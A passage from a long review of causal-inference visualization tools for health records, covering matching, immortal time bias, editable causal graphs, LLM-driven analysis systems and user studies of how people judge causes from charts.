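The even split does a little better. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, so the software ranks all 80 keyhole patients with large stones ahead of those with small stones. Patients with small stones fill the other 95 places in the similar group. The remainder all had small stones, and their success rate is 86.7%. A reader would see that the chosen and similar groups are alike and the remainder is different, and would conclude that the choice of operation makes no difference.

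The rules work better when the chosen group is small and the others include plenty of similar people. But in health records, a common treatment can cover a third of the patients or more. Builders who use this kind of chart should therefore choose the similar group by matching, and print the mix of confounders under each group so that readers can see whether the groups are alike.

### Did the charts help people?

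*An Empirical Study* tested charts of real datasets, on subjects such as credit cards and family income, with 32 current or former university students. Each person saw some datasets with only the chosen group, some with the chosen group beside everyone else, and some with all three groups. People described the charts almost perfectly in every format. The format significantly affected their answers to causal questions, such as how the data would change if people got divorced, and they answered best with three groups.

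On simpler predictions, such as what happens to the remaining loan when credit limits rise, the three formats did not differ significantly overall. However, showing three groups worked better than showing only the chosen group when the researchers compared just those two formats.

| | Chosen group only | Chosen and everyone else | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, simple prediction | 72 seconds | 117 seconds | 155 seconds |
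| Average time, causal question | 131 seconds | 170 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Datasets recalled afterwards, average | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.78 |

Recall may have been better partly because people spent more time with three charts. Some participants also found that the additional groups could "muddy the waters" when they conflicted with a first impression.

The gain on causal questions is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what counted as a right answer. For the simple predictions, Wang and colleagues hid the last 5% of each dataset and checked the answers against it. Hidden records can show whether people with higher credit limits owe more, but not whether raising someone's limit would make them owe more. The researchers describe no answer key for the causal questions. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the causal relations people perceive, and so can't be sure whether participants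 were judging causes or associations.

For *Beyond Correlation*, the same researchers avoided this problem by generating health data from a causal graph in which they set how strongly each variable affected the risk of death. They asked 20 people with some experience of data analysis to find the five strongest causes. For half of the participants, the program used a counterfactual ranking, which ordered variables by how far the chosen group differed from the other two groups, with more weight on the similar group. For the other half, it ranked variables by ordinary correlation. Participants with the counterfactual ranking found on average 1.4 more of the five causes, and did not differ significantly from the others in speed or confidence.

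This is better evidence, but mostly about the ranking. The program listed the variables in order, so people could do well by picking from the top of the list without understanding the comparison. In interviews before the design work, five of six visualization experts had trouble seeing what the remainder group was for. The data also included the variables in the graph, so the test doesn't show how the method handles an unrecorded confounder.

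To evaluate CoFact, Kaul and colleagues had 30 people look at data on house prices, COVID-19 policies and reoffending, and rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that a factor influenced an outcome. Half saw the similar group and half did not. For factors the researchers classed as weak, average confidence was 3.26 with the similar group and 4.32 without it. For strong factors, it was just over 5 either way. When people who had worked without the similar group later saw it for one weak factor, a score for the risk of violent reoffending, their confidence fell from 5.33 to 3.13.

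But a factor counted as weak if CoFact found little difference between the chosen and similar groups. The experiment therefore shows that people notice the similar group and adjust their confidence to match, which helps only if the software has picked that group well. If CoFact had applied its rule to the kidney stone data, people would probably have become less confident that the choice of operation matters, although open surgery had better results for both small and large stones.

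### Causes that readers supply themselves

In the CoFact study, the similar group made no significant difference for one weak factor, the date when a US state told people to stay at home. Kaul and colleagues suggest that people had trouble setting aside what they already knew about the pandemic. Other experiments show that people read causes even into charts that show only an association.

Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, gave 136 people the same made-up data with different labels, such as eating breakfast and school grades. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that one caused the other. Average agreement was 77 for a two-bar chart, 71 for text with the same figures, 68 for a line graph and 67 for a scatter plot, which shows every data point. When people described the data in their own words, they drew a causal conclusion from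 the text in 39% of cases and from the scatter plot in 21%. Two people who saw bar charts mentioned experiments, although the researchers had told them the data came from a survey.

In a second experiment, with 129 people and no meaningful labels, much of this came from how coarsely the chart grouped the data. Agreement with a causal statement averaged 85 with two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. A chart comparing treated patients with similar patients has two groups, so people will probably tend to read it as causal even if the matching is poor.

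In the breakfast experiment, the labels mattered far more than the type of chart. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues measured what people believe before they see any data. They asked 92 people to rate 56 pairs of concepts from 1 to 5 by how much one causes the other. For alcohol and liver disorders, 85 chose 4 or 5, and for ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 chose 1. Another 229 people then rated the same pairs while looking at charts of invented data, with associations ranging from none to very strong.

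Both the earlier belief and the chart affected the ratings. On average, ratings moved a little over a third of the way from what the first group had believed to what the chart showed, and the chart had less influence where that belief was strong. These averages are rough, since the model explained only about a fifth of the variation in how far ratings moved, and the beliefs and ratings came from different people.

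People also seem to look for confounders mainly when a result surprises them. In *Contextualization or Rationalization* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026), 60 people online and 10 in person described scatter plots in which a trend and separate clusters were about equally easy to see. The researchers put different labels on the same plots. When the labels suggested a causal link that most people believe in, 34% of the online descriptions used openly causal language, compared with under 3% for other labels. When a plot conflicted with people's expectations, they tended to explain it away with missing data or an outside factor.

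A family doctor who already expects the newer diabetes drug to prevent strokes is unlikely to consider whether patients' ability to pay could explain a chart that shows this effect. The tool should therefore list the confounders missing from the records next to every result, especially results that match what clinicians expect.

### What similarity cannot fix

Patients who are alike in every recorded way can still differ in unrecorded ways that affect the outcome. In the kidney stone example, experienced surgeons may have done more of the open operations. Suppose an experienced surgeon adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success with either operation, and that such surgeons did 60% of the open operations and 33% of the keyhole ones. That 27-point difference, multiplied by 0.20, would account for all 5.4 points of open surgery's lead. Perfect matching on stone size would not reveal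 this. A display can at least include the calculation, so that a urologist who knows the hospital can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

Patients can also be matched on too many variables. The published rules for counterfactual charts compare people on every variable except the one that defines the chosen group. In a hospital's records, that would include complications after surgery and, taken literally, the outcome itself. Matching on complications can hide part of a treatment's benefit, as in the infection version of the kidney stone example. Someone still has to decide which variables come before the treatment and affect both treatment and outcome, which requires a causal graph even if the reader never sees it.

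Timing is a further difficulty because an untreated patient has no treatment date. Doutreligne and colleagues use the records of 18,421 intensive care patients in Boston to show what can go wrong. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All of them received crystalloids, salt solutions that help restore blood volume, and 3,559 also received albumin, a blood protein, within the first 24 hours. The study asked whether albumin prevented deaths over the next 28 days. Pooled results from randomised trials had shown no clear effect.

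The researchers started follow-up for everyone at the first dose of crystalloids. When they allowed more time for patients to start albumin, it looked much more effective, because patients had to live long enough to get it. This is the same immortal time bias as in the earlier diabetes example, and matching on age or test results does not remove it.

Matching can avoid the bias if the analyst chooses each partner as of the time treatment started. If a patient starts albumin six hours after the first crystalloids, the partner should be someone who was alive and had not had albumin at six hours. The analyst matches the two on measurements up to that hour and starts follow-up for both then. A later blood pressure reading should not be used, because albumin may already have changed it. The analyst also has to decide in advance how to handle a partner who gets albumin the next day. The chart should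 state when follow-up starts for each group, since the bars don't show it.

### Showing the result under several analyses

Reasonable analysts make different choices, and a single figure hides how much those choices matter. Doutreligne and colleagues reran the albumin study with different choices, which they call a vibration analysis. Besides the time window, they varied two main things:

- **Confounders.** The albumin patients were sicker. For example, 80% of them needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 42% of the others. Leaving the drugs patients received out of the adjustment made little difference, but leaving out the laboratory and other biological measurements produced a sizeable bias.
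- **Statistical method.** Ensembles of decision trees came closer to the trials' answer than a simpler model that treats each factor's influence as a straight line. Methods that model both who gets the treatment and who survives gave the narrowest ranges.

They could tell which analyses were better because trials had already measured the treatment's effect. That effect was close to zero, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same methods would detect a real benefit. Without a trial, nobody can pick the best analysis this way, so readers need to see the results of all the reasonable ones.

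The display for the kidney stones could look like this. The ranges were calculated from the 1986 table using standard methods, and the figures for surgeons are invented.

| Analysis | Open surgery's lead | 95% range | Patients it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, reweighted by stone size | 5.4 points | −1 to 12 | All 700 |
| One-to-one pairs | 5.4 points | −3 to 14 | The 334 with a partner |
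| A partner for each open-surgery patient, with reuse | 4.8 points | −4 to 14 | The 350 who had open surgery |
| Everyone, if experienced surgeons did 60% of open and 45% of keyhole operations | 2.4 points | −4 to 9 | All 700 |

The first three rows agree closely, but this is weak reassurance because they all adjust for the same single confounder. The last row shows how much the lead depends on something the hospital did not record.

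The raw comparison, in which open surgery trails by 4.6 points, doesn't belong in the table. It differs from the first row only in ignoring stone size, which everyone agrees is a confounder, so including it would make the result look more uncertain than it is. A builder can show it separately and explain why it is wrong.

The builder should publish the list of analyses before running any of them, because leaving out a row can change the impression so much. Otherwise a vendor who wants to sell the model could drop the row about surgeons.

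## Letting users question and correct the model

A published list of analyses covers only the choices that the builder thought of. A urologist may doubt that surgeons at her hospital chose the operation by stone size, or may think that an arrow in the causal graph points the wrong way. Some software lets her change the arrow and see how that affects the result. Users of the Japanese what-if simulator and CoFact can change a patient's values or choose a group of patients, but they can't alter the graph.

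### Editing the kidney stone graph

The kidney stone data show why a learned graph may need correcting. The PC algorithm first checks whether treatment and success are associated, without holding anything else fixed. The gap between the success rates, 78.0% and 82.6%, is small enough to be chance, so PC drops that link. Stone size is still linked to both, and PC treats it as a common effect of two unrelated things, as it did with breathlessness earlier. The resulting graph wrongly shows the operation and its success as causes of stone size, which was set before the operation.

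Suppose the urologist has repaired this and has the correct three-arrow graph in front of her. She can then question any arrow in five steps:

1. She selects the arrow from stone size to treatment.
2. The screen shows the arrow's support and the data behind it. Of the patients with small stones, 24% had open surgery, compared with 77% of those with large stones. A gap that wide would appear in practically every resampled dataset, so the link has about 100% support.
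3. She deletes the arrow or reverses it.
4. The software refits the model, works out again which variables are confounders, and recalculates the treatment effect.
5. She compares the new fit and the new effect with the old ones, then keeps the change or undoes it.

The table shows what she would see for several edits, each made to the correct graph. The fit score is the one used earlier to evaluate arrows, and higher is better. The software adjusts for any variable with arrows into both treatment and success.

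| Edit | Change in fit score | Open surgery's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4 points |
| Delete stone size → treatment | −97.4 | −4.6 points |
| Reverse it, to treatment → stone size | 0 | −4.6 points |
| Delete stone size → success | −8.9 | −4.6 points |
| Delete treatment → success | +4.8 | None, because the graph now rules out an effect |

If a user deletes the arrow from stone size to treatment, the model no longer treats stone size as a confounder and stops adjusting for it. The estimated effect of open surgery then changes from a 5.4-point advantage to a 4.6-point disadvantage. The user can see that something is wrong because the model fits the records much worse. The edited graph implies that surgeons ignored stone size when choosing a treatment, which the records contradict.

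Reversing the arrow between stone size and treatment does the same damage, but the data can't reveal the mistake. The original and reversed graphs both join every pair of variables, so either can reproduce the table of 700 patients exactly. To catch the error, the user has to know that a stone's size is set before the operation.

The last row shows how editing to improve the score can mislead a user. Deleting the arrow from treatment to success improves the score but removes the one effect that the urologist wanted to estimate. The score improves because, within each stone size, the two operations' success rates differ too little, with 700 patients, to outweigh the penalty for an extra arrow. Even PC's absurd graph scores 2.1 points better than the correct one. Software should keep the arrow from treatment to outcome even when deleting it would improve the score.

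The same edit can also have different results in different programs. Some programs calculate an effect by simulating the outcome from every variable with an arrow into it. Such a program would still use stone size after the first deletion, because the arrow from stone size to success remains, and would still report 5.4 points. The screen should state which method the program uses.

### Tools for analysts

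*The Visual Causality Analyst* (Wang and Mueller, 2016), from Stony Brook University, is one of the earlier tools for editing causal graphs. It starts from a graph that an algorithm has learned, lets the user change any link, and recalculates the strength and statistical significance of the links as the user works. Wang and Mueller wanted a person involved because the data do not determine the direction of some links.

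Its successor, the Causal Structure Investigator (Wang and Mueller, 2017, *Visual Causality Analysis Made Practical*), also rates each arrow. A green plus beside an arrow means that removing it would worsen the fit score, and a red minus means that removing it would improve the score. Larger marks mean larger changes, and a coloured bar shows how the latest edit affected the whole graph. In the kidney stone graph, the arrow from treatment to success would get a red minus.

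The successor also lets users split the data and learn a separate graph for each part, to address Simpson's paradox. But splitting by a variable amounts to adjusting for it, so splitting by something that happened after the treatment can hide part of the treatment's effect. The software can suggest groups, but it can't determine which make causal sense.

Wang and Mueller demonstrated both tools on case studies and left user studies of the newer tool's graph drawings for later. One case study used county statistics from 11 swing states in the 2016 US presidential election, and they wrote that the analysis had "explained the major reasons behind Trump's victory". County percentages can't show how individuals voted, let alone why, so the example is more useful as an illustration of how easily people read too much into a tidy graph.

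Causalvis, a later tool, covers more of the work of estimating a treatment effect. Guo, Karavani and colleagues (2023), in *Causalvis*, designed it after interviews with eight specialists in causal inference. It runs inside JupyterLab, a programming environment that data analysts use, and has four parts:

- A graph editor. The user marks one variable as the treatment and one as the outcome, and the software colours the confounders, the variables that lie on the path between treatment and outcome, and the common effects. Reversing the arrow from stone size to treatment would change stone size from one colour to another.
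- A check on whether the treated and untreated groups are alike, which lets the user pick out patients who have no counterpart in the other group.
- Charts of how the effect differs between subgroups.
- A history that stores each version of the graph and each selection of patients with the resulting effect.

The editor also accepts variables that the dataset doesn't contain, such as surgeon's experience.

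Eleven specialists tried Causalvis in sessions of one to two hours, following guided tasks on the records of 395 Portuguese school pupils. Five of them had also been in the design interviews. They liked editing the graph by hand and the automatic colours, but one called the colours "a double-edged sword" because someone could draw the graph wrongly and then trust the labels. Several wanted to write notes on arrows and compare two versions of a graph side by side. Guo and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure whether the tool improved anyone's estimates. The participants were analysts, so the study doesn't show how well doctors could use the editor.

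One participant hoped to see the effect stay roughly the same across versions, as a sign that it was sound. Stability is a good sign only if the versions differ in something important, such as which confounders they adjust for.

### Tools for clinicians

MIIC is a causal discovery program with an interface for medical staff. *Interactive exploration of a global clinical network* (Sella, Hamy and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the records of 1,197 patients with breast cancer who had chemotherapy before surgery at two sites of the Institut Curie in France. The resulting network has 94 variables. A clinician can search for a variable, see its neighbours, and click on a link to get a chart of the two variables it joins.

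The lines show how much can be learned from the data, which a graph with an arrow on every link would not show. A grey arrowhead marks a cause, and a dashed line with two arrowheads marks an unrecorded common cause. A red or blue arrowhead could mean either, and a line without arrowheads means that the direction cannot be determined from the records.

The chart behind a link can mislead because it plots the association with nothing else held fixed. A doctor who clicked on a link between treatment and success in the kidney stone data would see the raw totals, where the keyhole operation has the higher success rate. A better chart would show the comparison before and after adjustment.

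Clicking through the breast cancer network revealed more than 15 links to the treatment centre. For example, only one of the two sites offered a particular kind of reconstructive surgery, and the sites differed in patients' incomes and in how pathologists scored tumours. An analyst who knew this would treat the centre as a possible confounder. The network also linked taking more drugs for other illnesses to fewer local relapses. Sella and colleagues suggest that some of those drugs may act against cancer. But patients taking them also tended to get milder chemotherapy, a difference that a doctor should question.

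Sella and colleagues explored the network themselves and compared it with published findings. They didn't test it with other clinicians, and the tools they describe are for inspecting links, not changing them. *Learning interpretable causal networks from very large datasets*, which applies MIIC's successor to about 400,000 breast cancer records, also uses expert knowledge to confirm or dismiss the learned arrows.

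Clinicians can give II-KEA their knowledge as text. Han, Hu and colleagues built the system, described in *No Black Boxes* (2025), to predict a patient's diagnoses at the next hospital admission. It runs three language model programs in turn. The first searches a collection of documents and summarises what is relevant. The second draws a causal graph of the patient's past and possible future diagnoses, scores it against hospital records and revises it. The third writes the prediction and an explanation.

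Clinicians can contribute in two ways. They can replace the collection of documents, which affects the graph. They can also type a comment, such as a concern about kidney disease, but only the last program uses it, after the graph is finished. A kidney specialist can use a comment to get more kidney diagnoses in the prediction, but not to correct an arrow in the graph.

Han and colleagues did not test either route with clinicians. When they measured accuracy, they left the comment empty and filled the collection with Wikipedia pages. Removing the document search barely lowered the score. They demonstrated the comment on one randomly chosen patient, and the system moved kidney diseases up the list in response. On one of the two hospital datasets, II-KEA beat the best competing model by 28.6 to 25.4 on a combined measure of correct and missed diagnoses. On the other, they report a lead of 2.44%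 in the text, but their table has II-KEA slightly behind, at 29.9 to 30.2. These scores measure prediction, so they don't show whether the arrows are right.

### Software that runs the analysis and writes the report

*CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026) presents a system that lets users ask for an analysis in plain English instead of using a graph editor. The user uploads a file and types a request. Language model programs then check the data, choose a causal discovery algorithm, run it, look for loops in the graph, propose changes to remove them, and write a report. Afterward, the user can move the graph around and ask follow-up questions.

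Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a well-known dataset of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. The system chose the PC algorithm, and its report recommended two of the molecules as priority targets for drug research. When the user asked how changing one molecule would affect another, the system combined the learned graph with background knowledge to answer.

That answer may be unreliable, because the system doesn't yet calculate the size of effects. Zhu and colleagues list this as future work, along with a way for experts to give feedback in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Researchers have also used this dataset as a benchmark for years, so the language model was probably trained on text describing the correct network. It would not have that advantage with a hospital's own records. Zhu and colleagues report no test with users.

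### Four clinicians rank first and look afterwards

The closest thing to a test with clinicians comes from a hospital in San Francisco. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of eleven proposed changes would shorten hospital stays the most. The hospital had tried none of them, so its records could not show their effects directly.

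For each patient, a language model read the notes and drew a graph of events, with an arrow wherever one event had to wait for another. For example, a discharge decision might wait for a heart scan. The system then estimated how much sooner the patient would have left if the change had sped up particular events. The language model drew 1,531 graphs, averaging 14 events and 21 arrows each.

Five members of the hospital's improvement team, all co-authors, corrected a sample of the graphs for two of the changes. They saw one question at a time, with the model's reasoning and quotations from the patient's notes, and kept more than 90% of the arrows they reviewed. They started from the model's graphs instead of drawing their own, which probably raised the agreement. They also could not add events, including causes the model had missed.

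Two reviewers who checked the same 45 arrows seldom agreed about what to delete. The published agreement rates imply that both kept 36, both deleted one, and they disagreed about the other eight. Seven of those eight disagreements were about whether an event before discharge had delayed it or only preceded it. That is the central causal question in this study, and one reviewer's correction would not have settled it.

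In 19 of the 24 cases, the corrections did not change the estimated time saved. But for the proposal to speed up scans, the estimates before and after correction differed by an average of 8.1 hours, which is large compared with the 19.6 hours the system estimated the proposal would save per eligible patient.

Four clinicians, two of them authors of the study, then judged the ranking separately. Each saw the model's three highest-ranked changes in an order that did not reveal the model's ranking, and ranked them by how much inpatient time they would save. The page showed the model's estimates only after the clinician had ranked the changes. The three changes were to follow up on late consultations, such as those with physiotherapists and social workers; to finish scans within a day if they were holding up a discharge decision; and to start planning discharge early.

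| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians 1 and 2 | Consultations | Scans | Discharge planning |
| Clinician 3 | Discharge planning | Scans | Consultations |
| Clinician 4 | Discharge planning | Consultations | Scans |
| Model | Consultations | Scans | Discharge planning |

Two of the four clinicians ranked the three proposals exactly as the model did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since four people ranking three items at random would produce at least two matches about 13% of the time. The other two clinicians put first what the model put last. All four ranked only the model's shortlist, so the exercise couldn't show whether a better proposal was among the other eight.

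The result has value only because the clinicians recorded their own ranking before they saw the model's. If they had seen the model's ranking first, they could have agreed with it because they trusted it, or because it is easy to think of reasons for a conclusion already on the screen. Nobody could then have separated their judgement from the model's.

Later in the study, after seeing the estimates, the clinicians agreed that the model was right to rank protected slots for urgent procedures above an automatic switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Two of them had just ranked early discharge planning first, but the clinicians also agreed that it often fails because patients have medical needs that a social worker can't resolve. They may have learned something from the patient timelines, which they found particularly helpful, or they may have deferred to the analysis. Their comments don't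 show which, and the correct ranking is unknown without a trial of the changes.

### How editing goes wrong

A tool for editing the causal graph makes it easy for users to write their own beliefs into the model. A surgeon who prefers the keyhole operation can reverse one arrow and make that operation look better without changing how well the model fits the data. He may do this in good faith, since people look for confounders mainly when a result surprises them. The bias shows in the log of edits, where most changes move the estimate in the same direction and the editing stops soon after the estimate reaches the value the user expected.

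As a safeguard suggested by the hospital's procedure, the software can ask the user for a reason before it shows the new effect, and save that reason with the user's name in the arrow's record. It should keep the original estimate on screen beside the edited one. A second person should judge any important arrow without seeing the first person's decision, and if the two disagree, the screen should show the effect under both answers.

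The tool needs a different safeguard when the data can't settle an arrow's direction. Signs of this are that reversing the arrow leaves the fit score unchanged, or that support is split between the two directions, as with BMI and blood pressure. The tool should then tell the user that the fit score can't determine the direction and ask for a fact from outside the data, such as which event came first. If nobody has one, the tool should draw the line without an arrowhead and give the effect for each direction.

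Fluent reports are harder to check because a language model can describe an effect adjusted for twenty confounders and one adjusted for none in the same confident prose. The warning signs are a recommendation with no list of the variables adjusted for, and an answer to a "what if" question with no calculation behind it. A stronger language model will write a more persuasive report, but it can't test assumptions that are untestable from the records.

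The analysis software should therefore put the essential facts in a fixed table above the prose. The table should list the comparison, the confounders, the likely confounders missing from the data, the algorithm and the range. Sentences about individual patients should include a quotation from the notes, as the San Francisco system requires. A buyer can also test the system by deleting the stone size column from the kidney data, uploading the rest and asking which operation is better. The report should warn that doctors probably chose the operation based on how difficult the case was. It fails the test if it recommends the keyhole operation or concludes that the two are equally good.

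The last problem is finding time for review. One Causalvis participant met the subject experts only every week or two. In San Francisco, a patient's timeline averaged about 16,000 words, which takes an hour to read, so one person would need most of a working year to check all 1,531 graphs properly. Reviewers who are short of time accept nearly every arrow, spend seconds on each, and leave no comments.

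Builders can spare clinicians most of the work by testing the edits beforehand. The software deletes and reverses each arrow in turn, records how far the estimate moves, and asks the clinician about only the most influential ones. Arrow support would be a poor guide for choosing them. In the diabetes tool, the arrow from severe low blood sugar to falls has only 63% support, but changing it could not alter the estimated effect on strokes. The arrows from ability to pay have no support figure, but they determine whether the estimate adjusts for patients' wealth.

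This method can't find a variable that is missing from the graph, so the few minutes a family doctor has should include one open question: "What else affects both which drug people get and whether they have a stroke?"

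## Testing whether users judge causes better

Nobody could check whether the San Francisco clinicians' rankings were right, because the hospital had tried none of the proposed changes. To test whether a display helps people judge causes, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need a way to score people's confidence, because most data leave some doubt, and being 99% sure on weak evidence is a mistake even if the guess is right.

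### Causal support

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, proposed a measure called causal support. It compares two causal graphs, one with an arrow from a possible cause to an effect and one without it, by how probable each graph makes the data:

causal support = ln [ P(data, if the arrow exists) ÷ P(data, if it doesn't) ]

The ratio in brackets is the odds in favour of the arrow for someone who had no opinion beforehand. Anyone else can multiply their earlier odds by the ratio.

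Suppose four patients take a new drug and two of them get a rash, while none of four similar patients without the drug do. If there is no arrow from the drug to the rash, all eight patients have the same chance of a rash. If there is one, the drug gives those who take it an extra chance. Both chances are unknown, so the calculation tries every value from 0 to 100% and averages the results. These exact counts would come up 2.38% of the time without the arrow and 4.40% of the time with it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives odds of 1.85 to 1 in favor of the arrow, which is a probability of 65%.

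| Rashes with the drug | Rashes without it | Odds that the drug causes rashes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.85 to 1 | 65% |
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 448 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 to 21 | 5% |

The top two rows show the same 50-point difference in rash rates, but the larger study justifies near certainty and the smaller one only mild suspicion. Someone who compares only the heights of two bars would judge both studies the same way.

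Researchers score a person by asking for their odds on many datasets and plotting these against the correct odds, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line through the points is the person's sensitivity. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means that the person gives the same answer whatever the data. Someone with a slope of 0.25 would give odds of about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%, when the correct odds are 448 to 1. Researchers also check whether people lean towards one graph when the data favour neither.

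Causal support has a serious limit for health records because it compares only the graphs that the researcher supplies. If neither graph for the kidney stone data included stone size, causal support could be calculated precisely but would not account for the effect of stone size on both treatment choice and recovery.

It is also unclear how closely people ought to match the Bayesian benchmark. Jessica Hullman, in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, doubts that people easily translate their beliefs into probabilities that add up to 100%, or that they ever feel they have listed every possible explanation. Some of the gap between people and the benchmark may therefore come from how researchers ask the question. This problem affects every display, so comparing displays is safer than judging how badly people do overall.

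### Five displays of the same patients

*Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021) describes two online experiments that used causal support. Participants played an analyst whose company wanted to know whether various treatments prevent various diseases. For each dataset, they saw how many people received the treatment, had the disease, and carried a gene known to cause it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five displays:

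- a text table, which gave the number of people with the disease out of the total in each group
- an icon array, with one dot per person, filled in for those with the disease
- a bar chart
- a bar chart that users could split or merge by gene or treatment, by clicking on the headings
- three linked bar charts, for treatment, gene and disease, in which clicking on a bar limited the other charts to the people in that bar

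In the first experiment, 408 people compared two graphs, one in which the treatment prevents the disease and one in which it does nothing. They split 100 votes between the graphs for each of 16 datasets, which each covered 100 to 1,500 people. They earned a 25-cent bonus each time they came within five votes of the correct split, but got no feedback during the experiment.

Sensitivity was far below 1 with every display. People who had the linked charts but never clicked on them had a sensitivity of about zero, as expected, because those charts show whether treated people got the disease less often only after a click. People who clicked did reliably better, but only about as well as the other groups. Some of that gain may come from differences between people who chose to click and those who didn't. Splitting and merging the bars seemed to lower sensitivity, though that could be chance. People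 who used this feature split the data by gene almost as often as by treatment, although only the treatment split was relevant to the question.

On average, no chart reliably beat the text table. This weakens the case for interactive displays, since a table of counts takes very little work to make.

Kale and colleagues also found that people responded more strongly to evidence that a treatment didn't work than to evidence that it did. With icon arrays and the two ordinary kinds of bar chart, people were less sensitive to the evidence when samples were large, apparently because they avoided confident judgments even when the data were nearly conclusive. Such caution may help with national health records, since a large sample doesn't protect against an unrecorded confounder.

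The second experiment, with 519 people, was harder. The treatment always worked, and people judged what the gene did by dividing votes among four graphs, in which the gene affected the disease, affected whether the treatment worked, did both, or did neither. As in the first experiment, sensitivity was closer to 0 than to 1 with every display. Clicking on the linked charts seemed to help, but not reliably this time.

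Kale and colleagues also asked these people how they had used the charts, and 235 of the 519 gave no useful description. Of the other 284 people, 79% described a sensible way to check whether the gene causes the disease and 59% described a sensible way to check whether it blocks the treatment, but only 29% mentioned the sample size. Many people therefore knew which numbers to compare but still gave poor odds.

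The participants were paid US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and many found the task hard or were inattentive. The researchers had planned to drop anyone who put less than half of their votes on the likelier graph in either of two easy test questions. That rule would have removed 48% of the people in the first experiment, so they applied it only to the easier question, which removed 26%. They relaxed the rule for the second experiment too. Hullman thinks a follow-up with analysts would be worthwhile.

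### Who got the treatment

Kale and colleagues describe the second experiment as a test of whether people can detect confounding. But neither experiment included the main danger in health records, which is that patients who get a treatment differ from those who don't. The simulation gave the treatment to half of each sample, whether or not people carried the gene, as a randomised trial would. The gene only changed how well the treatment worked. Stone size also affects how well treatment works, but it influenced which operation patients got as well.

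In the version of the experiment where the gene has the strongest effects, 40% of people carry it, 76% of untreated carriers get the disease compared with 20% of untreated non-carriers, and the treatment works much less well in carriers. Doctors who knew that carriers were at greater risk might give the treatment to 75% of them and 25% of everyone else.

| | Half of each group treated, as in the experiment | Carriers treated more often, as in many hospitals |
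|---|---|---|
| Treated people who get the disease | 25.5% | 39.8% |
| Untreated people who get the disease | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| What the totals suggest | Treatment prevents about 17 cases per 100 people | Treatment causes about 10 cases per 100 people |

The treatment is equally effective in both columns. In the experiment, a person who ignored the gene would still have been right that the treatment works, and roughly right about how well. With the records in the right-hand column, that person would wrongly conclude that the treatment does harm. Kale and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether any of the five displays would help a reader avoid this mistake.

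### Interactive graphs in controlled studies

In experiments by Kleinberg, Marsh and others, people used static diagrams to choose a diet or a savings plan. A few researchers have run controlled studies of graphs that people can manipulate, though most of these studies were small.

In *An Exploratory User Study of Visual Causality Analysis* (Yen, Parameswaran and Fu, 2019), 24 people were given invented data on 9,000 crowdfunding projects. The success rate fell from month to month, and participants had to decide which of six other variables explained the fall. Two did, because they changed with the month and affected success. Two affected success but didn't change with the month. The last two could mislead participants because they changed with the month but had no effect on success. A drug that lowers blood pressure and also colours the urine could mislead people in the same way, because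 urine colour would be associated with blood pressure without affecting it.

The 24 participants judged 70.1% of the variables correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right about 68.6% of the true explanations, 87.5% of the variables that didn't change with the month, and only 54.2% of the traps. Fifteen participants did not make much use of both charts they needed.

A randomly chosen group also had a panel where they could arrange the variables as a graph. The software joined the variables with lines but gave no hint about which lines were causal. On a scale where 0 means people can't tell true explanations from false ones, the average was 0.59 with the panel and 1.11 without it. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). People with the panel also tended to use fewer kinds of chart, and those who used more kinds did better. Yen and colleagues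 suggest that a graph on the screen may lead people to focus too early on a few relations.

*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) tested an interactive graph of a causal model. Each variable has a dial, and turning it shows how the predicted outcome changes. When the user sets a variable by hand, the arrows leading into it fade, because its causes no longer determine it. Eighteen people without expertise in machine learning used this graph and SHAP, a common alternative that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both ran on the same model, with data on house prices and diabetes. Participants tried to reach a target, such as a cheaper house, with as few and as small changes as possible.

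People made an average of 3.00 pointless changes with the graph and 5.68 with SHAP, where a pointless change was one to a variable that could no longer affect the outcome. They also rated their understanding higher with the graph, at 6.11 out of 7 compared with 4.34. But neither the total number of changes (10.21 with the graph and 12.74 with SHAP) nor the time they took differed significantly. The study shows that people can learn how a model behaves from an interactive graph, but not that they would notice if the model were wrong, because the model's own outputs were counted as the right answers.

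Two controlled studies from autumn 2026 have more modern designs. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people the same two causal graphs, one on private tutoring and one on interest rates. Half also read a plain explanation, and the other half read a story with the same facts. Across six questions, 87.9% of answers were right with the explanation and 91.5% with the story. The analysis they had chosen as their main test found no clear difference, but a different analysis of the same answers found that the story group did better (p = 0.042).

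The questions were probably too easy to separate the two groups, since 76.7% of people got all six right. The story's clearest advantage was about nine points, on questions about how adjusting for something that lies between cause and effect changes an estimate. However, this result came from a secondary analysis of only two questions. Everyone saw the graphs, so the study can't show whether the graphs helped.

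Deng and colleagues then watched another 24 people use the graph, the explanation and the story freely. All of them used the graph or its numbers to orient themselves, and 20 used the plain explanation to check a detail, often whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. A plus or minus sign on each arrow would show this without any text.

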